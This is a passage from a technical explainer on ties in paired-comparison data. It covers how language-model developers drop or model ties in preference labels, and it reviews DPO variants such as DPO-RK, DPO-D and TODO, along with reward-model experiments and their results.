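A scale with more answer levels recovers more information. With the cutpoints that Agresti fitted to the seven-level ribbon scale, a comparison of two equally good ribbons would provide 0.323 units, or 97% of the maximum. If the secretaries had reported only wins, ties and losses, the figure would be 0.286. Distinguishing strong from mild preferences therefore adds about as much information as the tie option does, at least if people use the levels consistently.

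Adding up information over many answers also requires the answers to be independent. All 30 secretaries rated every pair of ribbons, and Agresti warns that one person's ratings may be related. The estimated scores are still right on average in a large sample, but the standard errors may be wrong. The published data don't include the individual records, so he couldn't check whether the ribbon ratings were related.

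### Experiments with "don't know"

Psychophysicists face a similar choice when they measure the faintest sound or light a person can detect. In a two-interval forced-choice experiment, a tone plays in one of two intervals, and the listener must say which. Unlike a taste test, this task has a correct answer, so researchers can see how often people guess right.

*Are you sure?*, a study of visual detection, describes the trade-off. Forced choice removes the effect of a person's caution, but lucky guesses make the answers less informative. Adaptive forced-choice experiments typically take 30 to 40 trials to estimate a threshold, about twice as many as yes/no experiments, which ask whether the person noticed the stimulus. But in a yes/no experiment, a cautious observer says "yes" less readily and so appears to have poorer sight. The factor of two does not measure the value of a tie button, because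 the yes/no task also asks a different question.

In *Adaptive threshold estimation with unforced-choice tasks* (2001), Christian Kaernbach studied a design between the two, in which listeners choose an interval or answer "don't know". A common adaptive procedure makes the tone one step quieter after a correct answer and three steps louder after a wrong one, so it settles at the level where the listener is right 75% of the time. A pure guess makes the tone one step louder on average, but each guess makes it either one step quieter or three steps louder. Making the tone one step louder after every "don't know" keeps the same average and removes the random variation from guessing, much as half-win coding does for ties.

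As with ties, how much a "don't know" option helps depends on what the listener would otherwise have done. Replacing a pure guess with "don't know" loses no information, but some is lost if the listener would have picked the right interval more often than chance.

The standard objection to the unforced design is that people differ in how sure they want to be before they commit themselves. In paired comparisons, this caution doesn't favor either item as long as the threshold is the same in both directions, but it does affect the size of the estimated gap. Suppose an analyst fits the Rao-Kupper model with a fixed threshold that implies a tie rate of t₀, while a judge's actual rate is t. For nearly equal items, the fit multiplies the true gap by

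(1 − t)/(1 − t₀)

With t₀ = 1/3, a cautious judge who ties half the time appears to see only 75% of the true gap, and a decisive judge who ties a fifth of the time appears to see 120% of it, even if the two perceive the items identically. Giving each judge a separate threshold fixes this if each has answered enough questions. After fifty comparisons of evenly matched items, a tie rate of one third has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which leaves an error of roughly 10% in the size of that judge's gaps.

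## What do language-model developers do with ties?

Most developers remove ties before training, or use a labeling form that can't record them. The form may have no tie button, or it may ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen answer, on a scale whose lowest level is still a preference. Developers may filter out ties, or pairs rated as similar, after collecting them. The training software may store each record as one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer, with no way to mark a tie. Developers may also generate many answers to a prompt and keep only the best and the worst, so nobody compares the close ones.

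### From video clips to chatbots

The early work kept ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or abstain by saying that they couldn't compare them. The researchers gave ties a training label of 0.5 and left out abstentions.

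They also ran experiments in which a program replaced the human and always chose the clip with the higher game score. In some Atari games both clips often scored zero, and the program then reported a tie. Christiano and colleagues say such ties are still quite informative for the reward model, as long as they are not too common.

OpenAI did the same with a model that answered questions by searching the web. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which annotators could rate an answer as better, worse or equally good. They again labelled ties 0.5. The evaluation also counted a tie as half a win, so the main result, that people preferred the model's answers to human-written ones 56% of the time, is an expected score, not a share of wins. For example, 50% wins, 12% ties and 38% losses would give 56%.

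A few months later OpenAI discarded tied pairs when it trained InstructGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the form encouraged labelers to give two answers the same rank if they seemed similar in quality, and labelers could skip a prompt whose task was very unclear. The description of the reward-model data gives the number of prompts but not the share of ties. If a labeler sorted nine answers into three groups of three, the result would be 27 decisive pairs and nine ties, so a quarter of the comparisons would be discarded. This loses less information than that fraction suggests, because two tied answers still have the same results against the six answers in the other groups, which pushes their scores together.

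Meta's form for Llama 2 had no tie button. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, annotators had to choose one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The lowest level combines a faint preference with no preference at all, and perhaps with an inability to judge. The developers nevertheless stored every pair as a chosen and a rejected answer. They then checked how often the finished reward models agreed with annotators on new pairs:

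| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Agreement on the lowest level is close to the 50% that guessing would give. This could be because unsure annotators mostly guess when they have to choose, or because the reward model misses subtle differences. The lowest level became more common during the project because the newer models more often gave two answers of equally high quality.

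On the safety form, annotators also marked whether each answer was safe, which identifies the "both bad" cases. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the safety pairs and safe in another 47%. Annotators still picked a winner in all of these pairs.

Some ties may also have disappeared when data passed from one developer to another. Meta combined its own data with public data sets, including OpenAI's web-search comparisons. The *Llama 2* data table lists 13,333 of these, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, but OpenAI collected about 21,500. Ties could account for part of the difference, along with any comparisons that OpenAI didn't release.

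For Llama 3, Meta again used four levels of preference, renaming the lowest "marginally better". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the developers used only pairs in the top two levels for reward modeling and DPO, and discarded pairs with similar answers. This also excluded "slightly better" pairs, for which the Llama 2 reward models had predicted the preferred answer noticeably more often than chance. The data table breaks comparisons down by subject and length but doesn't give the share discarded.

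The Llama 3 annotators could also edit the answer they had chosen, which produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The edited answer is presumed better than the chosen one, so the developers get a pair with a winner even if the two original answers were nearly equal.

### How a weak preference affects the loss

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the strength ratings, for developers who keep them. Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap in the Llama 2 loss, so that a stronger preference requires a larger gap, and tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. Tom Gunter and colleagues used probabilities as labels, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

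We can compare these methods by the slope of the loss when the reward model scores both answers equally, which determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart:

| Method | Push from the strongest preference | Push from the weakest preference | Gap at which the weakest push reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.95 | 0.50 | Never |
| Multiplied loss | 1.50 | 0.50 | Never |
| Probability label | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

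With a margin or a multiplied loss, even the weakest preference keeps widening the gap between the scores, though less and less as the gap grows. A label of 0.65 instead widens the gap only up to log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 and narrows any larger gap.

The methods would also handle ties differently. A multiplier of zero would drop the pair, and a label of 0.5 would be half-win coding. The margin method has no natural extension to ties, because the loss requires a winner and the weakest preference already has a margin of zero. When an unsure annotator guesses, the Llama 2 loss therefore treats the guess as an ordinary win, which adds the same noise as breaking a tie with a coin flip.

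Afsharrad and colleagues instead fit cutpoints to the ratings, as in the ordinal regression used for typewriter ribbons. They define the middle level of their scale as "approximately equal" or unsure, so it still mixes ties with abstentions.

### Recent data sets and recipes

Some developers still remove ties. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduces Arena Webdev Preferences, a set of 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites by the people who had requested them. To ensure quality, the developers removed all ties. They also required the two outputs to differ in at least 5% of their characters and the voter to have spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. The time limit addresses inattention directly, while removing ties discards careful judgments that the sites were equal along with careless clicks. The main description of the data doesn't give the number of ties removed.

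Other recipes don't need a judge. Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained a reward model to score research ideas on 19,670 pairs. In 1,271 of them, the researchers labeled the idea from the stronger of two language models as better, and in another 826 they labeled a human idea as better than an AI one. Nobody checked whether the two ideas in such a pair were equally good. Many other pairs consist of one accepted and one rejected conference submission. For these, the researchers set the required difference in average reviewer score to zero, so two papers with equal average scores can still become a chosen and a rejected idea.

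Forum votes are another source of pairs. *WorldPM* (2025) used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange and counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. If two answers have five votes each and the asker accepted one, that answer wins 6 to 5. This is a more sensible tie-breaker than a coin flip because acceptance is itself a judgment of the answer.

Training software makes it easy to leave ties out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, covers reward-model training with the open-source library TRL and presents a loss that takes one winner and one loser per pair, with an optional margin. A developer can still use half-win coding in this format by entering every comparison twice. The two entries for a tie name opposite winners, and the two entries for a decided comparison name the same winner.

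Selecting only the best and worst answers for comparison makes ties rare. Suppose the true scores of a model's answers to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two random answers are then 1.13 apart on average, while the best and worst of ten are 3.08 apart. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 2, the tie rate is 25% at the first gap and 6% at the second. Llama 3's developers used a related procedure to make examples for the model to imitate, generating 10 to 30 answers per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward, however small its lead over the runner-up.

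### Why AI judges give so many equal scores

AI models now do much of the labeling, and they often rate each answer separately on a scale of whole numbers, so two answers tie whenever they get the same rating. If a judge gives 60% of answers an 8, 30% a 7 and 10% a 9, two random answers tie with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%, even if the scale has ten levels.

Xin and colleagues measured how often 21 scoring systems gave exactly the same score to two research ideas of different quality. Language models that had to answer in whole numbers often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs. Reward models that produce decimals tied far less often, and the researchers' own two models tied on about 1% of pairs or fewer. When the researchers counted any normalized difference below 0.1 as a near tie, the rate for their own models was still below 8%.

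The format of the question matters as much as the choice of judge. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), AI judges assessed text descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings. When the judge Flash scored each description separately, it gave most of them a 0 or a 9, so half of the resulting pairs were ties. When it ranked a group of descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than a weaker model, Flash-Lite, when ranking landings, but 1.8 points less accurate when scoring them. With ties counted as half correct, a judge that ties on half of the pairs can be at most 75% accurate.

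A tie between two whole-number ratings is also different evidence from a judge's statement that two answers are equal. If a judge's underlying impressions are 7.4 and 7.6, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 7 and 8, so the second answer wins. Impressions of 7.6 and 8.4 are four times as far apart, yet both round to 8. In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie occurs when the perceived difference between two answers is below a single threshold, which isn't the case when each rating is rounded separately. Asking the judge to compare the two answers directly, with a tie option, comes closer to the model.

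### Reward-model tests without ties

The usual test of a reward model counts how often it gives the better answer a higher score. This test can't show whether the model scores equally good answers equally. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. One reward model scores red 2.0, violet 2.1 and brown 1.0, and another scores them 2.0, 5.0 and 1.0. Both models score both correct answers above the wrong one, so both have perfect accuracy. But if developers train a language model on the second set of scores with β = 0.1, the ideal result multiplies the odds of violet over red by exp(3/0.1), or about ten trillion.

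RewardBench 2, a 2025 test from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a subset called Ties for prompts like this one, which have several correct answers. Its score depends on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. The first model above meets both requirements. The second fails the gap requirement, because its correct answers span 3.0 and red is only 1.0 above brown. If it lowered brown to −5.0, it would pass while still favoring violet over red just as strongly. The requirement limits the preference among correct answers only relative to the gap between correct and wrong ones, not in absolute terms.

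Researchers who evaluate machine translation worked on a similar problem earlier. Human raters often give two translations the same score, but automatic metrics with many decimals almost never do. If raters score 30% of pairs as ties, a metric that never ties can agree with them on at most 70%. In 2023 Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag proposed tie calibration, which treats any difference in metric scores below a cutoff as a tie and chooses the cutoff that best matches human wins, losses and ties together. The same method would work for reward models, but it requires test pairs that people have judged equal.

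Xin and colleagues' test gives half credit when the scoring system ties, but every pair has a correct winner. To avoid borderline cases, they required average reviewer scores to differ by at least half a point, or citation rates by a factor of two. A low tie rate is desirable on such pairs, but we can't infer from it whether the same model would also separate two ideas that experts consider equal.

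Half credit can also hide how accurate a system is on the pairs it separates. The best of the other systems scored 62.8% on the pairs based on peer review, compared with 67.8% for the better of the researchers' own models. If that system tied on half of the pairs, it was right on 75.6% of the rest. At any tie rate above about 29%, it would be more accurate than the researchers' model on the pairs it separated, though these may also be easier pairs. The half-credit figure suits a developer who wants to sort every idea, but one who can send close calls to a human reviewer also needs to know the tie rate.

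### Reasons for dropping ties

Noise is a common reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports substantial disagreement, especially over similar outputs, even among labelers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. When choosing the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, compared with 25% for random guessing.

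People also agree more when ties are left out. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests an AI system for emotional support, cites agreement between humans of about 63% when ties are a possible label and 81% on pairs that neither person called a tie. For three pairs of AI judges, the figures were 66–76% with ties and 82–91% without. Some increase is expected, because two people who pick labels at random agree more often with two labels than with three. If all labels are equally common, chance agreement is 1/3 with ties and 1/2 without. The human figures are then about 45% and 62% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so agreement still rises after correcting for chance. But the comparison can't show whether this is because tie labels are unreliable or because the excluded pairs are hard to judge with any set of labels.

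The Llama 2 developers chose a simple comparison of two answers mainly because it let them collect a wider variety of prompts. They also argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot. With a fixed training budget, developers can train on more of these clear pairs if they leave out close ones.

Developers can also point to benchmark scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that small, carefully selected data sets produced the best reward models on the benchmark RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss averaged 93.8, higher than all the alternatives tested. This result supports careful data selection, but it is not evidence about ties, because all the losses use the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer and the benchmark contains only decided pairs.

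Evidence from forum votes weakens the argument that close pairs are mostly noise. *WorldPM* grouped its training pairs by the difference in votes and found similar benchmark results for every group. Training on mostly noisy pairs should have given worse results. However, votes from a whole community may be more reliable than one annotator's opinion, and a pair that differs by one vote still has a winner, unlike a tie.

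Liu, Pan and colleagues object that dropping ties wastes judgments that developers have paid for. They criticize Llama 3 in particular, because its annotators graded preferences on four levels and its developers then discarded two levels and merged the other two. They argue that discarding ties loses samples and that merging levels loses information about the strength of preferences. They also suggest telling annotators what each level means numerically, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

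How much a developer loses by dropping a tied pair depends on what the reward model would have predicted. If the model already gives the two answers the same score, a label of 0.5 produces no gradient, so dropping the pair loses nothing at that step. If the model scores them 1.39 apart, it predicts that the higher-scored one will win 4/5 of the time, and the same label pushes the scores together with a gradient of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Dropping the pair loses that correction. Training experiments could test whether such corrections produce better language models, but a developer can run them only if the ties are still in the data. Keeping ties in the stored data set, with a mark that lets users filter them out, would cost almost nothing.

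## Do training losses that model ties give better language models?

A loss that gives ties their own probability usually beats plain DPO when both train on the same pairs, ties included. Part of that advantage comes from ties hurting plain DPO, which has to treat each one as a win for one of the answers. The gains over dropping the ties, as most developers do, are small and inconsistent. Training on ties has a more reliable effect on reward margins, making the model less likely to score one of two equally good answers far above the other.

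### A loss with a term for ties

Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with one of the two classical models that allow ties. The rest of DPO can stay the same, because the step that rewrites rewards in terms of the policy's probabilities doesn't depend on the model of how judges choose. Each training pair is labeled as a win or a tie, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the tie model gives to that outcome.

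Write d for the reward margin of the first answer over the second, with the winner listed first if there is one. The Rao-Kupper version, DPO-RK, is then

win loss = −log σ(d − α)

tie loss = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(θ² − 1)

and the Davidson version, DPO-D, is

win loss = log(1 + e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2))

tie loss = log(1 + e^(−d) + νe^(−d/2)) + d/2 − log ν

Chen and colleagues assume that evenly matched answers tie half the time, so θ = 3 and ν = 2. (They give ν as 1, because they write the tie weight as 2ν√(λ_i λ_j).)

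The slope of each loss determines how hard a training pair pushes on the margin. A positive number in this table widens the margin and a negative number narrows it:

| Loss | d = 0 | d = 1.39 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, win | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| DPO-RK, win | +0.75 | +0.43 | +0.13 |
| DPO-D, win | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.18 |
| DPO-RK, tie | 0 | −0.49 | −0.85 |
| DPO-D, tie | 0 | −0.17 | −0.32 |

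Training on a win always widens the reward margin between the two answers. Training on a tie moves the margin toward zero, whether it is positive or negative, and DPO-RK does this more strongly than DPO-D. If the data record a tie as a win for one answer, plain DPO treats it like any other win and keeps widening a margin that should be zero.

Tied pairs have no effect at the start of DPO training because every margin is zero. They begin to matter only after the decided pairs have moved the model, and then they slow further changes to it.

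Davidson's model with ν = 2 is equivalent to half-win coding, so DPO-D with ν = 2 is too. Apart from a constant, its loss is twice the plain DPO loss with ties labeled 0.5 and β halved. Doubling the loss only changes the size of the training steps, so a developer could reproduce the DPO-D experiments with ordinary DPO software that accepts a label of 0.5.

### Translation and summarization

For translation, Chen and colleagues used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters. They generated 32 translations of each sentence with the model and scored each one against a human translation using the automatic metric BLEURT. The translations with the highest and lowest scores formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and plain DPO treated the one with the slightly higher score as the winner.

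For summaries of forum posts, they used Pythia-2.8B and an existing set of human comparisons, which had no ties. They first trained a DPO model on all the comparisons, then counted the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs. They used PairRM, a separate reward model, to judge the trained models' summaries against 256 written by people.

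They trained each method with a range of values of β and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each trained model had moved from the reference model. The table gives each method's best score, with the divergence in parentheses. Where several runs share the best score, the table shows the run with the lowest divergence.

| Training | Chinese to English (BLEURT) | French to English (BLEURT) | Summaries (win rate) |
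|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 (29) | 76.5 (11) | 71.5% (57) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 (18) | 76.4 (9) | 69.5% (71) |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (12) | 76.6 (13) | 68.0% (12) |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 (13) | 76.6 (10) | 71.5% (54) |

The Chinese column leaves out one run of DPO on clear pairs, with β = 0.1. This run had the highest BLEURT score, 67.7, but its translations were three times as long as the human ones and full of repetition, which BLEURT did not penalize.

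Chen and colleagues conclude that ties hurt plain DPO, and that DPO-RK and DPO-D match DPO on clear pairs while staying closer to the reference model. The lower divergence makes sense because the ideal policy gives two equally good answers the same probability ratio as the reference model does, and half of the training pairs in the translation data are ties.

The support for this conclusion varies by task. In Chinese, the tie-aware methods reach the same score at less than half the divergence. But the runs on clear pairs stop at β = 1.55, where the score had not yet started to fall, so a larger β might have lowered the divergence without reducing quality.

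DPO-RK has hardly any advantage in French. The DPO-RK run with the best BLEURT score produced translations about 20% longer than the human ones. It scored 31.4 on BLEU, an older metric that counts overlapping words, compared with 38.9 for DPO trained on clear pairs.

The summarization results give some support to modeling ties at low divergence. At a divergence of about 10, DPO-D won 67.2% of comparisons and DPO on clear pairs won 63.7%. At higher divergence, DPO on clear pairs did as well as DPO-D and better than DPO-RK. Neither difference is well established, because each win rate is based on 256 comparisons, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and every run used the same random seed.

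Chen and colleagues also checked whether their summarization ties were really ties. They swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair and trained plain DPO again, with β = 0.3. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, so which summary was labeled the winner carried little useful information in these pairs. With the same β, the win rates were 68.0% for DPO-RK and 68.8% for DPO-D.

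### Can the trained model recognize a tie?

A trained policy assigns a reward margin to any pair of answers, and the Rao-Kupper model turns that margin into probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie. With θ = 3, a tie is the most probable outcome when the margin is within 0.85 of zero. Chen and colleagues used this rule to classify 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations that they had kept out of training. The results for β = 0.1 were

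| Training | All pairs | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 60.1% | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 67.0% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 73.1% | 74.5% | 71.7% |

DPO-RK recognizes more than twice as many ties as DPO trained only on pairs with a clear winner, but it gets fewer of the clear pairs right. Even plain DPO learns something about ties when tied pairs are given arbitrary winners, because arbitrary labels on similar pairs roughly cancel out.

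A cutoff wider than the fixed one would not have helped DPO much, even though DPO generally produces larger margins. Its margins have a standard deviation of 13.2 on tied pairs and 12.0 on clear pairs, where they average 8.2. For DPO-RK, the standard deviation on tied pairs is 1.3 and the average margin on clear pairs is 2.9, so the two kinds of pair are much easier to separate.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 13.2 means that training changed the ratio of the model's probabilities for two translations by a factor of about 10⁵⁷, even though the translations are about equally good. A margin of 1.3 means a factor of about 440,000. Someone who wants a single translation may not care, since either would do. The change matters more if developers reuse the margins as rewards or want the model to keep offering varied answers.

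In slides for the version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Chen and colleagues add two other kinds of tie. The first is between translations that different automatic metrics ranked in different orders. The second is between two correct answers to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when all eight of a model's attempts at that problem were correct. They report that including ties improved performance in both cases, and they attribute the gain in mathematics to the model keeping more of its correct answers.

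Two correct solutions make an unusually reliable tie, at least if correctness is the only criterion. These ties also come from problems with no wrong attempt to contrast with a right one, so some of the gain could come from training on additional problems rather than from the tie loss itself.

### When AI models label the ties

To get pairs labeled as ties, Liu, Ge and Zhu started with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, more than 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which human annotators had to pick a winner. They asked two language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, whether the answers in each pair were equally good, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the data), and Qwen labeled 3,553 (about 2.2%).

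So few ties would have had almost no effect on training. Liu, Ge and Zhu therefore built smaller data sets with different shares of ties and trained Pythia-2.8B on them, once with plain DPO and once with the Rao-Kupper loss at θ = 5. Whichever of the two labelers had not labeled the ties then judged the results. The Rao-Kupper model's win rate against plain DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when all the pairs were ties. With Llama as labeler and Qwen as judge, it was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. It was slightly lower with the roles reversed, perhaps because Qwen's looser standard led it to label some pairs as ties that weren't really tied.

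The result for ties alone is weaker evidence for the tie loss than it looks. If training starts from the reference model, ties alone never change the Rao-Kupper model, so the judge is comparing the starting model with a DPO model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand nearly arbitrary labels. A win for the starting model shows that such training is harmful, which is a good reason to drop tied pairs, but it can't show that the tie loss taught the model anything. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to the data sets with a high share of ties.

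In a simulation with known rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu compared a reward model trained with ties to one trained on the same data with each tie replaced by a random winner. The model trained with ties recovered the true reward gaps more accurately, by 0.021 on average at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. This confirms the direction of their theorem that forced choices shrink the gaps.

They also tested their correction for data without ties. With Pythia-160M, a very small model, accuracy on held-out human preferences was 53.3% for plain DPO and 60.4% with the correction at θ = 5. With Pythia-2.8B, the corrected model won 55.8% of the comparisons that Llama decided and 53.7% of those that Qwen decided. The 53.3% baseline is barely better than guessing, so any change that made training more effective could have raised it. The published algorithm also adjusts the margin in the wrong direction, so it is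 hard to attribute its success to the theorem.

### Ties or just a margin?

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same Rao-Kupper loss to larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. The training pairs come from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each answer, and the paper counts two answers with the same score as tied. Every training set has 20,000 pairs, so ties replace decided pairs instead of adding to them. The paper sets α to 0.5, which implies that equally good answers tie about 24% of the time.

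They tested the trained models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives average scores:

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO beats DPO in all eight comparisons, but its largest lead, almost five points, comes from data that contain no ties. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a constant subtracted from every margin, so the tie term can't explain this lead. Adding ties to the training data raises TODO's best average by only 0.15 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama 3, while too many ties lower Mistral's score by more than three points. Before any preference training, Llama 3 scored 71.06, about the same as its best result afterwards.

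Guo and colleagues also ran one of the few tests with ties that people had reported. In a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, 29.4% of the comparisons were ties, a far higher share than the AI labelers found in HH-RLHF. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on such votes with and without ties, and did the same with UltraFeedback, for several values of α. They then measured how often each model favored the right answer in decided pairs. Including ties changed TODO's accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

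| α | UltraFeedback, 20% ties scored by GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties reported by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8 | +1.7 |
| 0.2 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.8 | No comparison, because one run diverged | −0.9 |

Human ties helped at the three smaller values of α, and GPT-4's ties hurt at all three. A likely reason is that equal scores from an AI judge partly reflect rounding, while a person who clicks "tie" has compared the two answers directly. However, the differences are small, and the UltraFeedback test has only 1,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

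For a developer who now drops ties, the relevant comparison is TODO with ties against plain DPO without them. On the Arena votes, TODO at α = 0.1 was 78.5% accurate and DPO was 77.5% accurate. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which a GPT-4 model scores the answers out of ten, TODO scored 5.83 and DPO scored 5.50. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ties, the two MT Bench scores were nearly equal, at 5.96 and 5.94. These results are the experiments' best evidence for keeping ties, but they come from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

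The value of α that gave the highest accuracy on the Arena votes doesn't fit the data. At α = 0.1, the Rao-Kupper model allows a tie rate of at most 5%, but 17% of the training pairs were ties. So α is evidently a tuning parameter here rather than an estimate of how judges behave. With a threshold this small, the loss is almost the same as plain DPO with each decided pair entered once and each tie entered twice, with opposite winners.

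With a larger threshold, α = 1.2, training diverged on three of the four data sets. Chen and colleagues used nearly the same threshold, log 3 (about 1.10), and reported no such failures, so the safe range probably depends on the model, β and the learning rate. At Guo and colleagues' usual threshold, α = 0.5, the model assigns two equally good answers only a 24% chance of a tie. A tie is therefore never the most probable outcome, and the model can't classify any pair as one.

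### Finer scales

Liu, Pan and colleagues object to the Rao-Kupper loss for reward models because it adds a parameter to tune, and a longer rating scale would need several more. They also argue that a reward model only has to capture people's overall preferences, whereas someone forecasting football matches needs the probability of a draw. They prefer half-win coding and its extension to longer scales, where "slightly better" might get a label of 0.8.

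A developer whose data include ties can estimate the threshold along with the rewards, so the point about tuning is weaker than it looks. Agresti estimated three cutpoints from the typewriter ribbon data, and the ordinal regression that Afsharrad and colleagues proposed in 2026 also fits its cutpoints to the ratings. The advantage of half-win coding is its simplicity, and the DPO-D results suggest that it may perform nearly as well.

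Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that finer labels are less noisy, provided the average label still equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 0.8, a win-or-lose label has a variance of 0.16. With 60% wins and 40% ties, each tie scored as 0.5, the average is the same but the variance falls to 0.06. If the scale has a level at exactly 0.8, every label can take that value and the variance can be zero.

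They formalize this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit pure noise. A random step, such as flipping a coin for every 0.5, can always turn a finer label into a win-or-lose label, and the finer label is the average of the labels that step could produce. They prove that averaging out this randomness never increases the Rademacher complexity, so the standard bound on overfitting becomes tighter or stays the same. The theorem does not predict accuracy in practice.

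To find out, they used a reward model with 27 billion parameters as a stand-in for the population. From its probabilities they drew labels at several levels of detail and trained two smaller reward models on them. These are the average accuracies over five runs on RewardBench, whose pairs come from a different source than the training data:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 76.7% | 82.4% |
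| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option gives at least about two-thirds of the improvement that exact probabilities would. The labels made less difference on held-out pairs from the original data, where all the models were already about 93–94% accurate.

The gains of about 3.5 points on RewardBench are larger than TODO's gains from ties, which were at most 1.7 points on the Arena votes and far smaller on the benchmark averages. But the simulated judges are ideal, since they satisfy the assumption about average labels by construction and declare a tie whenever the population is evenly split. Real judges often pick a winner in such cases, as they did with identical potato chips, and each guess brings back the noise that the tie label should remove.

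### Do ties save labels?

None of these experiments measures how many judgments a developer could save by keeping ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues come closest in a second test, in which they kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, original data | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, original data | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
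| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

A reward model trained only on ties fails because it can fit every label by giving all answers the same score. Its loss settles at 0.693 (log 2), the value that equal scores produce.

Models trained on 8,192 decided pairs and 24,576 ties (75% ties) did about as well as models trained on 32,768 decided pairs. No model was trained on the 8,192 decided pairs alone, so the result doesn't show whether a tie is worth as much as a decided pair. If accuracy had already leveled off at 8,192 decided pairs, the ties may have added nothing.

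Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the score gaps. Liu, Pan and colleagues measured how well each model's predictions matched the large reward model's probabilities. Gemma's loss fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Scoring every answer equally would give a loss of 0.693, so at 6.48 Gemma must have been very overconfident on some pairs, even though it usually ranked the answers correctly. This fits what Chen and colleagues saw in their reward margins. Developers who only need to know which answer is better gain little from this improvement, but reinforcement learning and DPO depend on the size of the gap.

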